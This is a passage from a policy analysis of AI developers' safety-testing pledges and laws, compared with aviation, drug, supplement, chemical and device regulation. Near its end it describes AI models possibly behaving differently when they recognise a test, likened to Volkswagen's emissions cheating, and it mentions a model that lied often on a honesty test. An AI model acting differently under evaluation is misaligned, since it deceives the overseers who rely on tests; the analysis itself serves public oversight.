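- xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

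Gallagher is a critic, and OpenAI may have been sincere in how it read its own document. But in all three cases, the company that wanted to launch also interpreted its own rule, and no outsider could overrule it before the launch. The xAI case is the least ambiguous, because the test worked and gave a clear result, and the company released the model anyway.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

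In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't call the risk low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. The second reason was that the federal government had done little about AI safety. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

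Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version of the policy, added that Anthropic's staff had felt great pressure under the old one to find that a model wasn't dangerous, because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous delay. He doesn't think they gave in to that pressure. Still, a pledge to pause gives the people who run the tests a reason to hope the model passes, especially if the pledge is strict.

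Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that, from its second version on, the old policy had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund would rather a developer admit its limits than maintain a commitment it won't follow. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

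Many other observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The escape clause weakens the charge, though Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. Anthropic had also adjusted the policy under time pressure before. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question didn't require that coverage.

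Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains a conditional promise in place of the old one. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. This is close to the strategy in the repeated game, where each developer tests as long as the other does, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and if every developer waits for proof that the others are being careful, none may ever have to slow down.

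On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed within a week. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), they include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. A few have founded other AI companies.

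It is unfair to say Anthropic made the February change "quietly", since it announced the change and explained it at length. The complaint about racing is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped the pledge, arguing that a careful company must stay near the front to do any good, and a company that believes this will find it hard to stop at any particular point.

### When developers did wait

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where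 American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is too slow, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

This training delay is the best evidence that a leading developer will give up time without being forced to, and it came nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to do so. Some of the developer's motives were commercial, since stolen weights would be a disaster for the company as well as for everyone else. A delay to training is also harder for outsiders to verify than a cancelled launch.

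Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that morning. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because it covers one morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks, and investors may have been reacting to other news. If investors did reliably reward caution, the payoffs in the two-developer example would be very different.

Other developers have also delayed full releases. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3. None of these delays lasted more than a few months. Companies have also continued to give unreleased models to government evaluators, although some stopped sharing them with Britain's AISI in September at the White House's request. Developers seem willing to accept a short wait, particularly if refusing would anger officials, but they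 have stopped promising an open-ended pause while rivals continue.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is too recent to judge. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord sets out four layers of oversight, and the administration was considering making it binding. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

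### What the law now enforces

Two American states and the European Union have given legal force to parts of the voluntary system.

| | Must developers test? | Must outsiders test? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only as their own frameworks provide | No, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | In force since 1 January 2026 |
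| New York's RAISE Act | Only as their own frameworks provide | No | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for models that pose "systemic risk" | Usually, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could now end up in court, which was impossible when frameworks were voluntary. But a developer can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

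A developer can also choose which of its promises the law will cover. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If so, Anthropic's most detailed commitments remain voluntary, and California enforces a weaker set.

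New York's legislators originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law, and the amended law does not include the ban.

The EU Code goes furthest. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few people are qualified. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other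 way.

The fines differ even more than the duties. California's $1 million fine is far below the $500 million needed to change the decision in the two-developer example. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A fine of that size would change the decision only if the developer thought it had at least a five-in-six chance of paying it.

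### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes that covered areas such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks, and the association did not expel companies that failed to follow the codes.

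Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by how harmful it was. They compared each factory's emissions with what was normal for its size and industry, then combined the results into a score for each company. Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

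However, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers will probably test more carefully whether their weights can be stolen than whether their models can help someone make biological weapons.

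The nuclear industry's programme gave companies stronger reasons to comply. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and chief executives learn how they compare with their peers. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Under federal law, every reactor operator must also contribute if an accident at any US plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this kind of mutual dependence.

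Rees also shows how much INPO relied on the government. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then attacked the owner's recovery plan, and the company's top executives left. The owner took INPO's criticism seriously only after the shutdown. Safety improved greatly across the industry in those years, though nobody can cleanly separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's.

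AI testing in 2024 and 2025 looked much like early Responsible Care. Companies wrote their own codes and mostly judged their own compliance, and a company that fell short stayed in the group. AI testing has since acquired some features of the nuclear industry's system. Anthropic has let METR's evaluators work inside the company, somewhat as INPO's inspectors do, and the government has shown it can get a model taken off the market.

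But nuclear operators knew roughly what would prompt the regulator to act against them, and the commission published its inspection findings even though INPO kept its reports private. The White House's framework is secret, so a developer can't tell which test results would stop a launch. The threat gives it a reason to stay on good terms with officials but a weaker reason to test well. AI companies also have no common insurer that charges more for poor results and no duty to pay for one another's accidents.

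The nuclear institute had an easier task in one respect, because most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but not customers. AI developers can lose customers to competitors within weeks, so getting the same result from them would probably take stronger sanctions than the nuclear industry needed.

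## How aviation and drug regulators handled pressure for speed

Aircraft makers and drug companies also race their competitors, but they can't sell a new product in the United States until a federal agency approves it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both struggled to find enough expert staff, so the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. The FDA charges drug companies fees that pay for reviewers, and in return promises to decide by a deadline. Critics have blamed both arrangements for letting dangerous products through.

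### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets every relevant regulation, and the FAA must find that it does. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA writes a special condition for that aircraft. The FAA approves the factory and each finished plane separately. A type certificate typically takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the process that the Transportation Secretary requested from five aviation experts.

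A new version of an old aircraft can get an amended certificate instead of a new one. The FAA then examines only the changes and whatever they affect. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way, so some of the rules the plane had to meet dated from 1967, when the agency certified the first 737.

Congress has let the FAA delegate certification work since 1958. When the Special Committee reported, the FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff and relied on some 7,500 "designees", private engineers and inspectors who act on its behalf. Many designees work for the company whose product they are checking, and a large manufacturer such as Boeing has a unit of them. Designees are not allowed to approve unproven technology or grant exemptions. An FAA team supervises each unit and audits it in detail every two years.

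The committee argued that without delegation, the FAA would have a backlog that held up the industry, and that the agency's engineers gradually lose touch with new technology that designees work with every day. Congress agreed. In October 2018 it told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, and the first 737 MAX crash happened later that month.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and it wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the plane without simulator training. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing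 meets the air.

The FAA initially kept 58 of the certification plan's 93 parts and delegated the other 35 to Boeing's unit. It kept the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of design review before delegating them too. Delegation alone can't explain what went wrong, because FAA staff didn't know some of the most important facts about MCAS even while they were responsible for it.

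Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what Boeing knew from interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), includes these episodes:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's designees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the result.
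- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to this.
- In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS still dependent on one.
- In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

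The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. FAA and Boeing pilots had both tested MCAS in flight, but the rules did not require them to test how a mechanical failure and a human error might combine.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to switch off power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power.

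A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to update the flight manual with instructions for handling a runaway stabilizer, but it let the MAX keep flying. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX planes could crash over the fleet's lifetime.

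On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, again because a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

### What investigators concluded

Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the certification process, and investigators disagreed about what that meant. The House committee's staff said two crashes of an approved aircraft proved that the system was "fundamentally flawed". They accused the FAA of regulatory capture and excessive delegation, and cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding designees had felt "undue pressure". Republicans on the committee called the staff's report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents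 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the rules for amended certificates worked for separate changes but did not account for how changes add up and interact. They warned that as systems become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. They also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX's new design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

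The Special Committee was much more favourable. The experts it interviewed consistently said a completely new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer plane. It recommended keeping delegation and warned against dismantling the system. But its task was to improve the process rather than find fault, and many of the people it consulted worked within that process.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This finding fits the committee's evidence better than it fits the view that the FAA simply delegated too much. The FAA's own engineers might still have missed the danger in a complete new certification if Boeing had described MCAS to them in the same way.

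Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's delegated unit, and a company can be fined if its managers interfere with the unit's work. The Act also limits delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

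These changes address missing information more than staffing. Two months after the Act passed, the inspector general found that the FAA was still short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

### Why delegation survived

Supporters of delegation point to aviation's safety record. US airlines had 80.9 deaths per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 and 0.6 in fiscal 2019, according to the Special Committee. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted one passenger death on a US airline in more than ten years.

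The first comparison exaggerates the improvement, because fiscal 1996 included three major crashes that killed 499 people. The figures also exclude the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes, since neither plane belonged to a US airline. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also made flying safer, so not all of the improvement came from certification.

Still, the FAA expanded delegation over decades in which flying became much safer, and Canadian and European regulators delegate work too. This suggests that company employees can be trusted with some testing. In the MAX case, some employees found the danger, but the regulator needed a way to make sure it heard about their findings.

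### How drug companies came to pay for reviewers

A company that wants to sell a new drug usually tests it on people in three phases. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials before approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

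The FDA also depends on manufacturers' tests, because drug companies pay for and run their own trials. But it can stop a trial before it begins, and its reviewers examine the detailed results before deciding whether the company may sell the drug.

By the late 1980s these reviews were so slow that AIDS activists were protesting outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies and hire more reviewers. In exchange, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. A 1997 revision shortened the target for a standard review to ten months and kept six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

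The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average could stay above the deadline because the FDA can meet a deadline by returning an application with objections, and the company may then need another round of review.

By 2008, fees from drug companies paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Critics had warned from the start that the fees would make the agency too dependent on the companies it regulated. The law reduces this risk by charging companies whether or not the FDA approves their drugs, and by letting the agency collect fees only if Congress keeps up its own funding.

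### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard tested whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They first examined whether approval times changed after Congress introduced deadlines, using all the new drug compounds that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They then compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. In their first results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, 14 per cent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

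The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near the deadline was normal and not a sign of a rushed decision.

Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent had later received the FDA's most serious "black box" warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. Carpenter admitted that the team had omitted four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too, and released the raw data with a 151-page memo, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

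Those percentages are about 13 of 88 drugs and 11 of 226. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. But the result depends on a handful of drugs. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11 and 7 per cent, a gap that chance could easily explain. Throckmorton's objection therefore matters, because only 28 per cent of the drugs in the corrected data counted as near-deadline approvals.

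A later study by a different team makes the link more credible. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed 222 drugs, which the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They too found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline, according to Brennan (2017), *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. Neither study proves that the deadline caused the problems, because reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful drugs, which would then tend to be approved near the deadline even if nobody hurried.

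Faster reviews also saved lives. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. If these estimates are even roughly right, the fees and deadlines were worth having despite the problems that Carpenter's team found.

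### What carries over to AI

Both regimes differ from American AI testing in what happens when the government hasn't finished its work.

| | Aircraft | Drugs | Closed frontier models in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the testing | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The developer |
| Time for government review | Typically five to eight years | Target of ten months, or six for priority drugs | Up to 30 days, if the developer takes part |
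| If the review is unfinished | The plane can't enter service | The company can't sell the drug | The developer can release the model |

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA would be easy to copy in AI. Five developers paying $20 million a year each would give CAISSI the $100 million that Representative Obernolte thinks it needs. But each would supply a fifth of the fee income, so the centre would depend more on any one company than the FDA does. The fees would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked a finding could stop paying. CAISSI would also need a rule like the FDA's to stop Congress from cutting the centre's public funding when the fees came in.

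Deadlines are riskier to copy. A late FDA review keeps a drug off the market, but under OpenAI's proposal a late CAISSI review would not stop a release. Evaluators in a hurry could also drop the slowest tests and report on the rest. Congress could expose such omissions by requiring evaluators to list every planned test they did not finish.

The MAX case suggests two rules for AI developers' own testing. First, developers should have to pass on alarming results, even from informal tests. Boeing's designees had a formal duty to represent the FAA, yet they didn't pass on the simulator result. AI companies' testers have no such duty to CAISI. Second, developers should have to report changes made after an evaluation begins. Otherwise, an evaluator who tests an early version of a model may not know about later changes, like the FAA officials who didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

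The EU's Code of Practice also has a counterpart to the amended certificate. It lets developers skip outside evaluation of a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe. This saves effort when little has changed. But if each new model only needs to resemble the one before it, small changes could add up to a very different model that no outsider has fully tested. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders fully evaluated.

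Drugs need monitoring after release too. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If none of 1,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule can rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 3,000 could still have the side effect.

Drug monitoring is too slow to copy directly for AI. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, typically by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Developers would have replaced most AI models by then. The developer of a closed model should also find problems sooner than the FDA, which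 relies heavily on reports from doctors, patients and companies.

A regulator may also hesitate to use its power to withdraw a product. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash but chose a milder measure, and 157 more people died. For drugs, milder measures are often enough. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the safety problems led to 61 black box warnings, 59 public safety notices and only three withdrawals. The Commerce Department had no comparable range of powers over AI models in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic. A testing law could provide that range and require the regulator to explain publicly why it chose a mild response to a serious failure.

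### Where the comparison fails

AI models change much faster than aircraft or drugs. If CAISI took ten months to review a model, the FDA's target for a standard drug review, METR's time horizon for the best models would grow about sevenfold. The approved model would be badly out of date, and the developer would probably have trained its successor. An AI regulator would have to finish most reviews in weeks or spread them over each model's development.

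Test methods for AI are also less settled than those for drugs and aircraft. Drug reviewers can judge almost any new drug by whether patients who took it did better than a comparison group, a method researchers have refined for decades. Evaluators of AI models have no standard experiment of this kind. Aviation has detailed standards for wings and engines, but the FAA had the most trouble with MCAS, software whose danger depended on a faulty sensor and a confused crew. AI agents create similar problems but involve many more tools and people.

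Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Older products have done something similar only when people designed them to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Because engineers had written this behaviour into the software, investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find it by inspecting the weights. The equivalent of a road test is to study the model in real use, but outside evaluators would need the developer's records to do that.

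## What happened when other industries exempted classes of product from testing

The August 2026 framework exempts open-weight models from a review that closed models go through. Congress made comparable exemptions for dietary supplements, for industrial chemicals already in use in the 1970s, and for medical devices that resemble older ones. Each lasted for decades and led to at least one well-documented failure, which is partly why people still study them. Exemptions that caused no trouble get little attention, so these cases are better evidence of how an exemption can go wrong than of how often it does.

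### Dietary supplements

The FDA has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, but it doesn't have to approve a herb with similar effects. Congress gave its reasons for this exemption in the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*. Almost half of Americans regularly took supplements, safety problems were "relatively rare", and Congress wanted to protect people's access to supplements. About 600 manufacturers were then making some 4,000 products.

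Under the Act, a company can sell a supplement without approval. If an ingredient was not on the American market before 15 October 1994, the company usually has to send the FDA its evidence of safety 75 days in advance. To remove a supplement from the market, the government has to prove that it is unsafe, for instance that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that companies sold mainly for weight loss, was already on the market. The FDA had been receiving reports of harm since 1993, but it took 11 years to ban the herb and three more to win in court. FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) and later court records trace the steps:

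- In June 1997 the FDA proposed dose limits and warning labels.
- In April 2000 it withdrew the dose limits, partly because the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the evidence for them. The FDA had based its limit per serving on only 13 reports of harm.
- In September 2001 it banned some over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine, the herb's main active ingredient, with another stimulant or a painkiller. Supplements that combined ephedra with caffeine stayed on sale.
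- In February 2004 it issued a ban on ephedra supplements, which took effect that April.
- In 2005 a federal court overturned the ban. An appeals court restored it in August 2006, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007.

For most of that time, the FDA knew little about how often ephedra hurt people. Testifying to Congress for the GAO, Crosse (2003) said in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* that supplement makers did not have to send the FDA complaints or even tell it what they sold. One maker, Metabolife, had 14,684 records of calls reporting at least one health problem, more than six times the number of reports the FDA had received about all ephedra supplements in ten years. The calls included 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures or deaths. But some records described the problem in a single word, and Metabolife had not followed up systematically, so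 the records couldn't establish whether ephedra was the cause.

Good trials were scarce because the law did not require any. The FDA also thought it would be unethical to sponsor one after so many reports of serious harm, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*. The agency relied partly on a pharmacologist's estimate of the effects of low doses of ephedrine, based on studies of the related hormone epinephrine (adrenaline). The court that overturned the ban called this "a hypothetical mathematical model" and ruled that the government could not win by showing that nobody knew of a safe dose. The lack of data therefore favoured the product until the appeals court reversed that ruling.

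The FDA's ban on ephedra was effective. Emery reports in *FDA ban nearly wiped out deaths, poisonings from ephedra* that American poison centres recorded 10,326 ephedra poisonings in 2002 and 180 in 2013. They recorded 21 deaths from 2001 to 2004 and two in the next nine years. The FDA's ban didn't cause all of the decline, since Illinois had banned ephedra in 2003 and several large retailers had stopped selling it by that summer.

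Defenders of the 1994 law can point out that 21 deaths in four years is a small number for a product Americans may have taken 3 billion times a year. A trial before sale would almost certainly have missed deaths this rare, though even a small trial could have detected the rise in blood pressure and heart rate. Supplements as a whole also do little harm relative to their use. They cause more than 23,000 emergency visits a year in the United States, according to *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice*. Over half of American adults take them, so that is fewer than one visit a year for every 5,000 adult users.

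The exemption attracted products that did not qualify for it. In 2001 the FDA moved to seize $2.8 million worth of products labeled as supplements that contained synthetic ephedrine, which is legally a drug. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found unapproved drug ingredients between 2007 and 2016. The most common in sexual enhancement products was sildenafil, the drug in Viagra. The sellers were breaking the law, but nobody had to check their products before they reached shops.

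Congress has never reversed the exemption for dietary supplements. Since 2007 companies have had to report serious harm to the FDA, but they still don't have to list their products with it. There may now be about 100,000 of these products, a figure that the supplement seller Fullscript (2026) attributes to the American College of Physicians. In July 2026 the college called for much stricter regulation (*ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health*). Trade groups rejected its proposal to require approval before sale (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*), and the Natural Products Association (2026) warned that the proposal would raise prices and stop innovation. A more modest bill would have companies send the FDA their labels for a public database, according to the Council for Responsible Nutrition, another trade group.

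### Industrial chemicals

American companies need safety data before they can sell a drug or a pesticide. For most other chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new one, but let about 62,000 already in use stay on the market without new tests. Nobody could have tested so many at once, and Congress told the EPA not to create unnecessary economic barriers to innovation.

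Before the EPA could order tests of an existing chemical, it had to demonstrate certain health or environmental risks, the GAO reported in 2009. Each order also required a formal rule, which could take three to five years, and companies then needed at least two more years to do the tests, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*. The GAO found in 2006 that the EPA had ordered tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals since 1979.

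Under a voluntary programme, companies agreed to provide data on most of the roughly 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in the largest amounts, though they left out more than 200. The programme covered over ten times as many chemicals as the EPA had ever ordered companies to test. This favours voluntary testing, at least when the regulator can hardly use its legal power to require tests. But even with the data, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

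The EPA struggled to restrict even asbestos, which scientists had known for decades to cause cancer. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, ruling that the agency had not shown it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. According to the GAO, the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals by 1994, and *Toxic Substances*, a later GAO report, gave the same total in 2013.

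The EPA was much more active on new chemicals. By 2005 it had acted to reduce exposure to about 3,500 of the 32,000 that companies had submitted. Many of those actions were milder than a ban. Companies rarely tested new chemicals voluntarily either, so the EPA often had to guess at a chemical's toxicity by comparing it with similar molecules, which GAO auditors thought gave "limited assurance". Still, a chemical's age seems to have affected how the EPA treated it at least as much as its danger did. The exemption may even have discouraged safer substitutes, since a company could avoid review by continuing to use an old chemical.

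Nobody can say how much harm the untested chemicals did, because measuring it would have required the missing tests. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that an untested chemical isn't necessarily dangerous, and that testing them all would have made thousands of ordinary products more expensive. That may be true. In 2006 the European Union instead made companies produce the safety data themselves.

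Congress largely ended the American exemption in 2016, after 40 years. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction, and it can order tests without first finding a risk. It also has deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with ten, and must make a formal decision on each new one before a company can manufacture it. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. But the reform gave the EPA more work than its staff could handle, and the GAO warned in 2023 that without better planning the agency would probably keep struggling to recruit the people it needed to meet its deadlines.

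### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The riskiest medical devices normally need full FDA approval, which usually requires clinical trials. A 1976 law created a quicker route, now called 510(k) clearance, for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Without it, companies already selling devices in 1976 could have kept selling them while newcomers with nearly identical products had to run trials. The FDA now clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way.

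Before sale, the company has to prove only that its device is similar to an earlier one. The earlier device may never have gone through a full safety assessment, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), a summary of an analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It can even be a device that its maker has recalled, as long as the FDA didn't formally remove it from the market.

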